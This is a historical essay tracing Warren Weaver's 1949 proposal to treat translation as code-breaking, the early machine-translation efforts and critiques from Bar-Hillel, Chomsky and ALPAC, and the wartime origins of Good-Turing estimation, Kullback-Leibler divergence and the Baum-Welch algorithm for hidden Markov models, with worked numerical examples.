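According to Hutchins, Weaver wrote the memorandum because colleagues at the Rockefeller Foundation had urged him to develop his ideas, and he sent it to some 30 acquaintances, though DuPont says 200. Weaver warned that the ideas might be naive and said he hoped only to stimulate someone better qualified. He set out four approaches, "on levels of increasing sophistication".

Weaver began with words that have several meanings. A reader who sees a page through a hole one word wide cannot tell whether "fast" means rapid or motionless. If the hole widens to show N words on either side, the meaning becomes clear once N is large enough. Weaver wanted to know the smallest N that gives the right meaning in a tolerable share of cases. He expected it to be zero for an article on a known mathematical subject, very low for physics or engineering, and higher elsewhere. He thought it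 might also vary from word to word, and that the nearest nouns might be more useful than the nearest words of any kind.

Weaver saw that a machine could not store every phrase of 2N + 1 words. With his vocabulary of 2,000 words and N = 2, there would be 2,000^5 phrases, or 3.2 × 10^16. He called the number "horrifying" and trusted that researchers would find a more practical way to use the nearby words. Shannon had stopped at word pairs because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Weaver also assumed that relatively few nouns, verbs and adjectives are ambiguous, but Hutchins writes, "How wrong he was!" As an ordinary example of ambiguity, Booth cites a French dictionary that lists five English meanings for *chercher*, from looking for something to minding it.

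His next argument came from logic. In 1943 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, had published a mathematical model of networks of nerve cells. Weaver took from it the theorem that a machine with suitable feedback loops can deduce any legitimate conclusion from a finite set of premises. He inferred that translation is "formally solvable" to the extent that written language is logical, and he conceded that style and emotional content are not logical. This argument does not get very far, because the machine can carry out the deductions only after someone has supplied the premises. For translation, the premises would have to be a complete logical description of both languages, which nobody had.

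Cryptography came third in Weaver's memorandum and took up about a page. Weaver found it "very tempting" to regard a Chinese book as an English book written in a "Chinese code". He asked whether, if methods already existed for solving almost any cipher, the same methods might also work for translation with the right interpretation, and he thought that probably only Shannon could judge this. Weaver knew that Shannon's wartime analysis of cryptography was no longer secret and would soon be published, and Hutchins thinks Weaver had quite likely already read it.

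Even if he had, none of its mathematics appears in the memorandum. Weaver does not use entropy, redundancy or the amount of text needed for a unique solution, and he does not suggest assigning probabilities to candidate translations. He certainly knew Bayes' theorem, because the bibliography in Rees includes a 1920 paper in which he applied it to the size of people's reading vocabulary. He did take a tolerance of errors from cryptanalysis. He thought perfect translation "almost surely unattainable", but that a machine might keep its errors below a stated percentage at a stated level of confidence. He therefore called for statistical studies of meaning as a first step.

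Weaver called his fourth proposal "the most promising approach of all". He compared speakers of different languages to people in tall closed towers that stand on one foundation. They can barely hear each other when they shout from tower to tower, but they can talk easily if they go down to the great open basement they share. He suggested that the way to translate Chinese into Arabic might be to descend from Chinese to a "real but as yet undiscovered universal language" and come up again in Arabic.

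Weaver believed in the basement because all people have much the same vocal organs and brains, and their basic needs for language must have been similar. A South American recognises a Norwegian tree as a tree, and he thought languages might also share some quality beneath their differences. The logician Hans Reichenbach, who had lived in Istanbul and found Turkish grammar grotesque, had told him that apparently very different languages had important logical structures in common. Weaver was also struck that the Chinese words for "to shoot" and "to dismiss" resemble each other, as the two senses of "fire" do in English, but a few such matches will occur by chance among thousands of words. He admitted that the plan needed a tremendous amount of work on logical structure before anyone could mechanise it, and thought that the inventors of Basic English had made a start. Researchers could not properly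 test the basement idea until the 2010s.

Weaver wrote that the cryptographic idea was "a special case" of this last proposal. Gilman's technique could work on Turkish only because letters behave somewhat alike in Turkish and English, so a code-breaker who does not know the language already depends on something that languages share. The two proposals differ in the role they give English. If Chinese is coded English, then English is the plaintext, and the machine translates directly from Chinese into English. In the basement proposal, both languages are encoded forms of something else.

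Press coverage dropped Weaver's ranking. The article in Scientific American left out the basement and described a translating machine built "along the lines of wartime deciphering devices". According to Rees, Weaver considered the memorandum one of his two or three ideas that were both original and important.

### If Russian were a word code

Suppose Russian really were English with each word replaced by a fixed other word, as in the word cipher that Ravi and Knight used. Shannon's unicity distance, the key size divided by the redundancy, gives a rough idea of how much Russian a code-breaker would need. The illustration below uses assumed values.

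Take a vocabulary of 10,000 words. There are 10,000 × 9,999 × … × 1 possible keys, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 118,000, so the key contains 118,000 bits. If all the words were equally likely, each would carry 13.3 bits. Assume that a word of real English carries about 7.3. That lies between the 9.7 that word frequencies alone imply and the five or six that Shannon's guessing game suggests. The redundancy is then 6 bits a word, and

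118,000 / 6 ≈ 20,000 words,

or some 60 pages of print. Even this is too high because, as with simple substitution, a short text does not use the whole key. If word frequencies follow Zipf's rule, a text of 2,000 words contains only about 900 different ones. Their share of the key is about 12,000 bits, which 2,000 words at 6 bits each can just supply. The code-breaker could read that text but would still lack the other 9,100 entries in the dictionary, and the rarest word turns up only about once in 98,000 words.

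Libraries hold far more Russian than that, so on these terms Weaver's suggestion was reasonable in principle. But the unicity distance assumes unlimited time, and Weaver had no method for searching so many keys. The more basic problem is that Russian is not a word code.

Words in different languages do not match one to one. The most common word in English is "the", and Russian has no articles, so pairing the two languages' words by frequency rank would fail at the first pair. The French *cherchais* needs two English words, "I sought". In Shannon's terms, a dictionary entry is like a key, but the choice between a word's several translations is more like noise, because the right one changes from one occurrence to the next.

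The illustration can be extended to allow for this. If every foreign word has two English translations, equally likely each time, the key must list a pair of words for each entry, which takes about 256,000 bits. Each occurrence of a word also adds one bit of uncertainty, which leaves 5 bits of redundancy per word. The code-breaker then needs about 51,000 words of text.

Word order changes too. In French the adjective often follows the noun, so *une équation différentielle* becomes "a differential equation". Weaver quotes a newspaper correspondent, Max Zeldner, who predicted that a machine would begin the 23rd Psalm "Lord my shepherd no I will lack". In the worst case, the words of a sentence could come in any order. A ten-word sentence has 3.6 million possible orders, which adds 22 bits of uncertainty, or 2.2 per word. This lowers the redundancy to 2.8 bits per word and raises the text needed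 to about 91,000 words, the length of a novel.

These allowances are crude, and they leave out words like "the" that have no counterpart. Still, they suggest that the code-breaker's task takes longer but remains possible. It would become impossible only if ambiguity and word order used up all the redundancy of English.

### Booth's objection

The remaining difficulty is that a text has no single correct translation. In *The Origins of MT*, Andrew Booth and his colleague Kathleen Booth date this objection to a conversation he had with Weaver in New York on 20 June 1946. They write that the two men recognised that code-breaking "in no way resembled language translation", because a code-breaker knows in advance that there is a unique answer.

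That date, which would put the refutation nine months before the letter to Wiener, is probably wrong. The Booths were writing half a century later, and Hutchins (1997), in *Fifty years of the computer and translation*, found no documentary evidence that Booth and Weaver discussed translation in 1946. Booth was in New York to ask for money for a computer, and his report on the visit, dated 3 July 1946, does not mention translation. Their first documented conversation about it took place on 6 March 1947, two days after Weaver wrote to Wiener. Weaver suggested that a computer for non-numerical work such as translation would have a better chance of American funding.

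Booth's earlier accounts do not settle the matter. Booth (1957), in *Mechanical Translations*, dates the discussions to 1947. A year later he claimed to have had the idea of machine translation himself in 1946, but still placed the detailed discussion with Weaver in 1947. His history of the subject does not mention an objection about ciphers. In 1955, according to History of Information's *Locke & Booth Issue the First Book on Machine Translation*, he and Locke had dated the talks to 1946 and given a different reason for the disagreement. In that account, Weaver favoured cryptanalysis, while Booth preferred an electronic dictionary because early computers had so little memory. Locke says Weaver got the whole idea in 1946 from a sentence in a report by Booth, but that sentence comes from Booth's report of February 1948. Booth may well have raised the point about unique answers at some stage,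 but no record from the 1940s shows him doing so.

Weaver's memorandum describes a plan by Booth and Richard Richens, of the Bureau of Plant Breeding and Genetics, for a dictionary stored in a computer. If the machine could not find a word, it would drop the last letter and try again, until "running" yielded "run" and an ending to look up separately. It would then produce the translation, though Weaver himself adds in brackets that "of course 'the' translation doesn't exist".

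The objection is more fundamental than the other two. A cipher hides one particular message, which more ciphertext helps to identify, but the author of a Russian article never wrote an English version. If every sentence has ten acceptable translations, an article of 100 sentences has 10^100, so extra text adds good answers instead of narrowing them to one. Weaver could reply that a machine needs to find only one of them, and that the redundancy of English would still help it to reject the bad ones. But he also wanted to state the percentage of errors, which requires someone to decide what counts as correct. Friedman's test of a valid solution does not help, because two good translators working separately would not produce the same text. Weaver had evidence of this in his collection of editions of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which according to Rees came to include 160 different translations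 in 42 languages.

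## 1950–1966: Why the first translation researchers dropped the idea

Within eighteen months of Weaver's memorandum, several groups in America and Britain were working on translation by computer, but none of them treated it as code-breaking. The best-known arguments against statistical methods appeared in 1957 and 1960, so they cannot explain why researchers did not pursue the idea in 1950, but they help explain why hardly anyone went back to it.

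### The first replies

In November 1950 the Rockefeller Foundation wrote to people interested in "mechanical translation", as they then called it, to ask what they were doing. Loomis (1951), in *Memorandum from W.F.Loomis to Warren Weaver*, summarised the answers and listed the active researchers:

| Researcher | Place | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Huskey | National Bureau of Standards, Los Angeles | Planned trials on the SWAC computer; the money ran out in September 1950 |
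| William Bull and Victor Oswald | University of California, Los Angeles | Vocabulary counts (Bull); rules for German word order (Oswald) |
| Andrew Booth | Birkbeck College, London | Compact ways to store words in a computer |
| Richard Richens | Cambridge | A dictionary with rules for word endings |
| J. D. Williams | RAND Corporation, California | Small studies of ambiguity; no money for more |

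Loomis also named seven people who were interested but not yet working on translation. One was Shannon, who Weaver had thought was probably the only person able to judge the cryptographic proposal. Shannon replied that Bell Laboratories had talked about machine translation but had "not done anything yet."

According to Loomis, the active groups seemed to agree that the first job was to put a dictionary into a machine, which would print the possible translations under each word. Richens and Booth had already tried something similar with punched cards, and Hutchins (1997) reprints a sample in *First Steps in Mechanical Translation*. The French begins *Il n'est pas étonnant de constater* ("It is not surprising to find"). The output begins "v not is not/step astonish v of establish v", where v marks something left untranslated and the slash separates two possible meanings of *pas*.

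Some researchers did count words. At RAND, Abraham Kaplan studied Weaver's question of how much context is needed to settle a word's meaning. He concluded from mathematical texts that the most practical context was one word on each side, or two if one of them was an article, preposition or conjunction. Oswald found that a small stock of nouns covered 80 per cent of the technical nouns in articles on brain surgery, so a short specialised dictionary could cover most of a field's technical nouns. They used these counts to plan dictionaries and rules, but nobody used them to compare the probabilities of whole translations, as Shannon's cryptanalyst does with possible messages.

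Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first person to hold a post in machine translation, had doubts about using word counts. He was a logician who joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 1951 and also worked with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap on measuring the information in a sentence's meaning. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1951) argued that a machine could resolve ambiguity only if it knew how often words occur together, or if it could learn. But German had more than a million words in use, so the number of pairs alone would run into billions, and learning machines were still rudimentary.

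He also rejected the idea that a small dictionary would be enough. Ten thousand well-chosen words would cover over 90 per cent of a German text, but the missing words would be the rare ones, which are hardest to guess and carry the most information. By Shannon's measure, a word that makes up a tenth of a text carries 3.3 bits, and one that appears once in 100,000 words carries 16.6.

### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

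Bar-Hillel organised the first conference on machine translation at MIT in June 1952. One guest was Leon Dostert of Georgetown University, who had been Eisenhower's interpreter and had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials. Dostert was sceptical when he arrived, but by the end he wanted to build a translation system. He persuaded IBM to collaborate, and on 7 January 1954 an IBM 701 computer in New York translated Russian sentences into English in front of reporters.

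In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs the system from its designers' accounts. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, worked out the linguistic side. The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, which contained only the words needed to translate just over 60 chosen sentences. Most of these were short sentences about chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes."

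Each entry gave one or two English translations and up to three code numbers. The codes told the program which rule to apply and what to look for in neighbouring entries. It translated *vyelyichyina ugla* ("magnitude of angle") like this:

- *Vyelyichyina* has one translation, "magnitude", which the program copies out.
- The program splits *ugla* into a stem, *ugl-*, and an ending, *-a*. The stem can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code, 121, sends the program to the next entry to look for 221 or 222. The ending carries 222, so the program takes the second translation, "angle".
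- The ending's own code, 131, sends the program back to look for a 23. There isn't one, so it translates the ending as "of" and puts it before the noun.

This works because the Russian for "of coal" is *uglya*, with a different ending. Other codes worked only for the sentences in the demonstration. The program translated the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes", depending on a code attached to the word before it. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears", which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning." The program would also have chosen "appears" in a sentence calling Vladimir the director, which uses the same verb.

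The system used no probabilities. It came closest in its treatment of case endings, each of which had at most one English preposition. Garvin later admitted choosing the one that "impressionistically seemed the most frequent." A statistical system would have been hard to fit on the machine anyway, because the magnetic drum that stored the dictionary held about 41,000 characters, or some 7,000 words of running text. A code-breaker might need 91,000 words of Russian, by the rough estimate in the discussion of Weaver's idea.

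Reporters were impressed that the operator who typed in the sentences knew no Russian. Dostert forecast that machines might translate in important fields within five years, "perhaps three", and thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The sentences gave little support for these predictions, since they included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses.

Dostert chose Russian because Soviet science was expanding quickly, few American scientists could read its journals, and the government wanted to know what was in them. IBM had donated the computer time for the demonstration, but government agencies paid for most of the later research, and the Central Intelligence Agency sponsored work at Georgetown. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that worldwide spending on machine translation research grew from about $10,000 in 1952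 to $3 million in 1958, and that the full-time equivalent staff grew from three researchers to between 200 and 250. The Soviet Union had its own programme, and 347 people attended a conference in Moscow in May 1958.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel toured most of the American groups in late 1958 and concluded that many had the wrong goal. They wanted fully automatic translation as good as a qualified human translator's, which he thought impossible. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), an appendix to his survey, bases the case on a single sentence, "The box was in the pen." It follows a short passage in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it.

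Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who reads "The box was in the pen" in his story about John's toy box knows at once that the box is in the playpen. Grammar doesn't help, since "pen" is a noun in both senses, but readers know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. No dictionary or translation program contained that fact, so Bar-Hillel concluded that no "existing or imaginable" program could choose the right meaning, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

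Bar-Hillel's argument was also an attack on Weaver, who had written that a word's meaning becomes clear if one can see enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel said this was true only of intelligent readers, for whom authors write. A computer could store the whole book and still be unable to determine which kind of pen was meant. Word order matters too. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, so a program that relies only on which words occur together will choose the French *plume* (a writing pen) for both.

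Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". In a sense, people know infinitely many facts, because anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work these facts out when they need them, and nobody had a serious plan for making a machine do the same.

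Bar-Hillel showed that dictionaries and neighbouring words were not enough for adequate translation, which was a problem for rule-based and statistical methods alike. He criticised, among others, a Georgetown group that had sorted Russian chemical vocabulary into some 300 classes of meaning and claimed that this gave a unique, adequate translation.

But he did not show that a machine could never have the necessary knowledge. In this argument he assumed that people would have to supply the facts or a scheme for inferring them, and did not consider that a machine might learn the sizes of boxes and pens from what people write. In the same survey, though, he wrote that only machines that could learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would consistently produce high-quality translations. Present-day language models learn enough from text to translate his sentence correctly.

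Bar-Hillel also held Weaver to a higher standard than Weaver had set. He italicized Weaver's word "unambiguously", but Weaver had asked only for the right meaning in a "tolerable fraction of cases". Bar-Hillel admitted that some scientific articles might contain no sentences like his example.

Bar-Hillel's objection to accepting some errors was more practical. A program that always printed the most frequent translation of an ambiguous word might be right 95 per cent of the time. But its output would read smoothly, so the reader would have no warning of the other 5 per cent. Any system that writes fluently and is sometimes wrong has this problem. Bar-Hillel preferred a machine that printed the alternatives and let a human editor choose.

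### Colourless green ideas

Noam Chomsky, a linguist at MIT, had made a different case against statistics in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). He compared two strings of words:

1. Colourless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colourless.

Chomsky assumed that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. Any statistical model would therefore rule out both as equally remote from English. Yet English speakers recognise the first as grammatical, though it is nonsense, and reject the second. He concluded that statistics of this kind cannot explain what makes a sentence grammatical.

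Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, identifies a hidden assumption that a model must give zero probability to anything absent from its training sample. This is true only if the probabilities are the proportions observed in that sample, with no smoothing. I. J. Good had published a smoothing method in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book, and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had broken ciphers during the war.

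Pereira tested Chomsky's claim with a bigram model that sorts words into 16 hidden classes. The probability that word y follows word x is

P(y given x) = P(class 1 given x) × P(y given class 1) + … + P(class 16 given x) × P(y given class 16).

The model learns the classes itself from newspaper text by expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing the class behind each word pair and re-estimating the probabilities from those guesses. Words that occur in similar places end up with similar probabilities. The model can therefore give "colourless green" a reasonable probability without having seen it, if words like "colourless" often come before words like "green". For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, it has about 320,000 numbers to learn, while a full table of word pairs has 100 million.

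The model made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one. Sprouse et al., who argue that grammar is more than probability, give a ratio of about 38 based on three-word sequences. The ratio depends heavily on the model, but the grammatical sentence is more probable in both cases.

This refutes the claim that every statistical model must treat the two strings alike, but it does not show that being grammatical is the same as being probable. Each extra word lowers a sentence's probability, so a long grammatical sentence will usually score below a short ungrammatical one, and no single cut-off can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

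Translation does not need such a cut-off. Once a program has found the right English words, it only has to rank the first string above the second to put them in order. Even if Chomsky was right about the theory of grammar, a language model could still be useful to a translator.

Chomsky also complained, as Manning (2003) reports in *Probabilistic Syntax*, that probabilities mix in facts about the world. For example, "New York" is more common in text than "Dayton, Ohio", though not for any linguistic reason. That may be a fault in a theory of grammar, but it is an advantage for translation, because Bar-Hillel said the machines lacked facts about the world.

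Chomsky's influence was nevertheless large. Pereira describes a forty-year split between his followers and researchers in Shannon's tradition. According to Bar-Hillel, Chomsky had a strong influence on the MIT translation group by 1958. But his work also caused problems for rule-writers. He had shown that the standard method of dividing sentences into nested phrases could not fully describe a language, and Bar-Hillel's doubts about fully mechanical grammatical analysis came directly from conversations with him.

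The French linguist Georges Mounin attacked the cryptographic idea point by point in 1964. Schwartz writes in *The History and Promise of Machine Translation* that specialists considered Mounin's rejection definitive well into the 1980s.

### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the National Research Council set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies that had been funding machine translation for ten years. ALPAC commissioned a study by the psychologist John Carroll on how to measure translation quality. According to Schwartz, Carroll developed nine-point scales for intelligibility and informativeness and applied them to three human and three machine translations of a Russian scientific article. The informativeness scale measured how much readers still learned from the original after reading the translation, so a good translation scored low.

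In its 1966 report, ALPAC found that the government's demand for translation did not justify using machines, and that machine output was too poor to use without human editing. The report reprinted some of the sentences from the 1954 demonstration to contrast them with the worse results of later programs on ordinary scientific text. The committee recommended that the government fund basic research in computational linguistics and tools to help human translators, rather than machine translation.

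Federal funding for machine translation almost disappeared for the next twenty years, though research continued in Europe and, on a smaller scale, in the United States. ALPAC had judged programs built from dictionaries and hand-written rules. The committee could not test Weaver's cryptographic proposal, because nobody had built a translation program that used it.

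## 1941–1987: Statistical methods that passed from secret code-breaking to speech recognition

While translation researchers wrote dictionaries and rules, code-breakers in Britain and America continued to work with probabilities in secret. At least two of their methods were later used in speech recognition. Good–Turing estimation, which assigns a probability to events not yet observed, comes from Alan Turing's section at Bletchley Park, Britain's code-breaking centre in the Second World War. Researchers at a Princeton institute that did mathematical research for the National Security Agency developed the training method for the hidden Markov model, which is used to infer an unseen sequence from an observed one.

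### Turing's decibans

I. J. Good arrived at Bletchley Park on 27 May 1941, a chess champion with a new Cambridge doctorate in pure mathematics. In *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, Zabell (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct his work there.

Turing's section worked on breaking the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine, which used a different substitution alphabet for each letter of a message, depending on the positions of three rotating wheels. Operators chose the three wheels from a set of eight and put them in order, which gave 336 possible arrangements. Turing's code-breaking machine, the Bombe, took about 20 minutes to test one arrangement, so a single Bombe would have needed about 112 hours to test them all. Turing so devised a pencil-and-paper method, Banburismus, which in favourable cases identified the right-hand wheel and left only 42 arrangements to test.

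Banburismus relied on finding stretches of two messages that operators had enciphered with the wheels in the same positions. At each place in these stretches, the machine had applied the same substitution to both messages, so the ciphertext letters agreed wherever the plaintext letters did. Friedman's index of coincidence measures this rate of agreement, which is about one place in 17 for two pieces of German naval text and one in 26 for two random strings.

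Turing measured the strength of this kind of evidence with a ratio. Write H for the hypothesis that the two messages line up, and E for the observed letters:

P(E given H) / P(E given not H).

Multiplying the old odds on H by this ratio gives the new odds, which is another form of Bayes' theorem. Turing took logarithms of the ratios so that people could add scores instead of multiplying. His unit was the deciban, a tenth of the score for a ratio of ten. He named it after Banbury, where printers made the paper sheets for the method.

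Two letters at the same place are 26/17 times as likely to agree if the messages line up as if they don't, so each agreement adds 1.85 decibans and each disagreement subtracts 0.09. Enigma messages had at most 200 letters, and two messages that line up over 200 letters score only 4.2 decibans on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.6. That was too little when the code-breakers might have 50 possible alignments to compare. Turing therefore gave extra weight to runs of agreement. When a common word falls at the same place in both messages, several letters in a row agree, so runs are far more common than they would be if letters were independent.

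Good soon suggested scoring in half-decibans and rounding to whole numbers, after calculating that the rounding would lose little information. This halved the time that Banburismus took.

In September 1943 Good moved to the section attacking Tunny, a cipher machine that the German army used for teleprinter messages. The first pair of wheels had 1,271 possible settings. If the best setting's score was so high that chance would produce it only once in 30,000 trials, the staff divided 30,000 by 1,271 and put the odds on that setting at 23 to 1. The real odds were about 3 to 1, and Zabell got 2.97 when he simulated a typical case. The staff had calculated only how often a wrong setting would score so high, whereas Turing's ratio also takes account of how often the right one would.

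### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

In the Enigma example, two messages that line up earn an average of 0.021 decibans per letter. Good called this average the expected weight of evidence. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler published a general treatment of it in 1951, and it is now usually called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two sets of probabilities f and g over the same n symbols, it is

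f_1 log(f_1/g_1) + f_2 log(f_2/g_2) + … + f_n log(f_n/g_n).

It measures how strongly each observation favours f over g, on average, when f is true.

Shannon's four-letter language, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, makes a simple example. Let f be these probabilities and let g give each letter 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/8 × (−1) + 1/8 × (−1) = 0.25 bits per letter,

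which is the redundancy of the language. Redundancy is therefore the average evidence per letter that a string comes from the language and not from a random source. That is why it determines how much ciphertext a code-breaker needs.

The divergence also measures how many extra bits per letter a code uses when it is based on a wrong model. Someone who encodes this language as if all four letters were equally common will use 2 bits per letter instead of 1.75. The 2 bits are the cross-entropy, which is the entropy of the language plus the divergence of the model from it. Researchers still use cross-entropy to score language models.

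Kullback and Leibler both had careers in code-breaking. Kullback worked in the US Army's Signal Intelligence Service, Friedman's organisation, during the war and retired from the National Security Agency in 1962. Leibler became director of the Princeton institute. Good wrote in 1980 that he had used a symmetrical version of their measure in classified wartime work, and that Kullback was also an "intensive user". Zabell suspects that Good was claiming priority. This evidence doesn't show whether Kullback and Leibler came to the measure through ciphers or through statistical theory.

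### Probabilities for things nobody has seen

Before sending a message, a German naval operator picked a group of three letters from a book that listed all 17,576 of them in scrambled order. He used the group to set his machine and disguised the group with one of nine tables. The British eventually had these tables, but they still had to find out which one was in force each day.

Operators tended to pick groups from the tops of pages, so the code-breakers could undo the disguise with each of the nine tables in turn and see which gave the most popular groups. For this they needed a probability for every group, but they had seen most of the 17,576 only a few times or not at all. The obvious estimate for a group seen r times in a sample of N is r/N. This is zero for a group that has not appeared, so a single new group would rule out the correct table.

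Turing's solution was to look at how many different groups had appeared once, how many twice, and so on. If N_r is the number of different items seen exactly r times, he replaced the count r with

r* = (r + 1) × N_(r+1) / N_r

and used r*/N as the probability. The total probability of all the unseen items is N_1/N.

Suppose a sample has 1,000 observations, with 300 items seen once, 100 seen twice and 50 seen three times:

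| Times seen | Different items | Their total share by simple counting | Adjusted count | Their total share by Turing's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | 0 | – | 0.30 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.30 | 2 × 100/300 = 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.20 | 3 × 50/100 = 1.5 | 0.15 |

Each row gets the share of probability that simple counting gave to the row below it. This follows from setting aside each of the 1,000 observations in turn and checking how often the same item appears in the other 999. In 300 cases it does not appear, so the chance that the next observation is a new item is about 0.30. In 200 cases it appears exactly once, so the items seen once should together get about 0.20.

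*Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events*, from the University of Pennsylvania, tests the rule on transcripts of conversation. The first 100,000 words included 2,748 that occurred only once, so the rule predicts about 2,748 new words in the next 100,000, and the actual number was 2,510.

The formula becomes unreliable for larger counts, because few items share the same count. Gale's *Good-Turing Smoothing Without Tears* gives counts of sound patterns in speech. Five patterns occurred six times, eleven occurred seven times, one occurred ten times and none occurred eleven times. The raw formula would raise a count of 6 to 15.4 and cut a count of 10 to zero. Good suggested smoothing the numbers N_r first, even by drawing a curve freehand. Gale, who worked at Bell Laboratories, fitted a straight line to their logarithms.

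At Bletchley the method became less useful as German operators crossed out the groups they had used and the popular ones ran out. Good found a replacement on a night shift, using the two extra letters that operators had to choose themselves. These were not random either, so about twenty messages were enough to identify the table.

With Turing's permission, Good published the formula in *Biometrika* in 1953, as a way to estimate from a sample how common different animal species are. He mentioned that it might also apply to an author's vocabulary. He credited Turing with the formula but could not say what it had been for, and the journal left out his employer, the code-breaking agency GCHQ. He first said publicly in 1976 that he had worked at Bletchley, and first revealed in 2000 that the code-breakers had used the formula against the naval Enigma.

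Language Log's *Good is dead* (2009) gives a different version, in which the code-breakers used the formula to judge whether a string of letters was German. Zabell's version is more reliable because it draws on Good's own later account. In that version, Turing was estimating the habits of operators, not the statistics of a language. Because the formula assumes nothing about language, Good could easily present it as a method for ecology.

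Good worked at GCHQ from 1948 to 1959, and almost nothing is known about those years except that he spent some time on VENONA, a project to read Soviet messages. When an interviewer asked in 1993, he replied that it was better not to say anything.

### Hidden Markov models at Princeton

From 1962 to 1964 Good was a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), whose Communications Research Division in Princeton did the National Security Agency's mathematical research. The mathematician Lloyd Welch was then working there on hidden Markov models. Jack Ferguson, who joined in June 1962 and heard Welch's talks, described the work by email in *A conversation with John (jack) Ferguson about Lloyd Welch* (2023). He mentions Good as a former colleague but does not describe him as contributing to Welch's work.

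In a hidden Markov model, an unseen chain of states produces the symbols that people observe. In an example from *A Revealing Introduction to Hidden Markov Models* (Stamp, 2021), the states are hot and cold years before the invention of the thermometer, and the symbols are indirect evidence of the temperature. The model consists of the probabilities of starting in each state, moving from one state to another, and producing each symbol from each state.

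A substitution cipher fits this description too. The states are the plaintext letters, a table of letter pairs gives the probabilities of moving between them, and the key determines which symbol each state produces.

Welch wanted to learn the model's probabilities from the observed symbols alone. Suppose the text is ATAT and the model has two states. As a first guess, the chain starts in each state with probability 0.5 and switches state with probability 0.6 at each step. State 1 produces A with probability 0.6 and T with probability 0.4, and state 2 produces A with probability 0.4 and T with probability 0.6.

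- The forward step goes from left to right. For each position and state, it computes the probability of producing the text so far and ending in that state. For the first A, this is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for state 1 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for state 2. For the T that follows, it is (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.4) × 0.6 = 0.156 for state 2 and, by the same method, 0.096 for state 1. Adding the two figures for the last letter gives the probability of the whole text, 0.064.
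- The backward step goes from right to left and computes the probability of the rest of the text, given the state at each position. Multiplying the forward and backward figures and dividing by 0.064 gives the probability that a particular state produced a particular letter. For state 1 and the four letters of ATAT, the results are 62, 36, 64 and 38 per cent.
- Re-estimation treats these percentages as fractions of a letter. State 1 produced an expected 2.00 letters, of which 1.26 were As, so its new probability of producing A is 0.63. The same kind of counting changes the other probabilities.

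With the new numbers, the probability of the text rises from 0.064 to 0.073. Repeating the cycle leads towards a model in which one state always produces A, the other always produces T, and the two alternate. With two states, a text of 1,000 letters has 2^1000 possible paths, but the forward step needs only about 4,000 multiplications to account for all of them.

According to Ferguson, the Russian engineer Ruslan Stratonovich had described the forward and backward calculations and the way to combine them before Welch, who had not seen his paper. But Stratonovich assumed that the model's probabilities were known. Welch added the step of re-estimating them, arguing heuristically that the new numbers should be better because they took account of all the data.

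His colleague Leonard Baum agreed but wanted a proof. Baum noticed that the probability of the observed text is a polynomial in the model's parameters, with no negative coefficients. The re-estimation rule multiplies each parameter by the polynomial's derivative with respect to that parameter, then rescales the results so they add up to one. For the polynomial x²y, where x and y must add up to one, the rule reaches the maximum, x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, in a single step. Baum had a programmer try the rule on many polynomials, and the value rose every time.

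He put the problem to visiting mathematicians for a summer or two until Jack Eagon found a proof that the rule never makes the model worse. The rule can still settle on a model that is not the best possible, so the starting guess matters. The main papers appeared in 1966, 1967 and 1970. The title of Baum and Eagon's 1967 paper mentions "a Model for Ecology", and Good had also used ecology for Turing's formula.

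Baum called these models "probabilistic functions" of Markov chains. Lee Neuwirth, another mathematician at the institute, coined the shorter name "hidden Markov model" and probably also named the Baum–Welch algorithm. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Hidden Markov Models*, still teach the algorithm as the key method for training these models on unlabelled data.

The Baum–Welch algorithm is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin described in general form in 1977. Its forward and backward steps estimate the hidden states, and re-estimation chooses the parameters that best fit those estimates. Baum felt insulted by the 1977 paper and responded severely. Ferguson concedes that EM is probably more general, but says the paper's examples were all mixture problems, which the Princeton group regarded as a trivial special case of their own method.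 Much of the group's work on extending the method never appeared in print.

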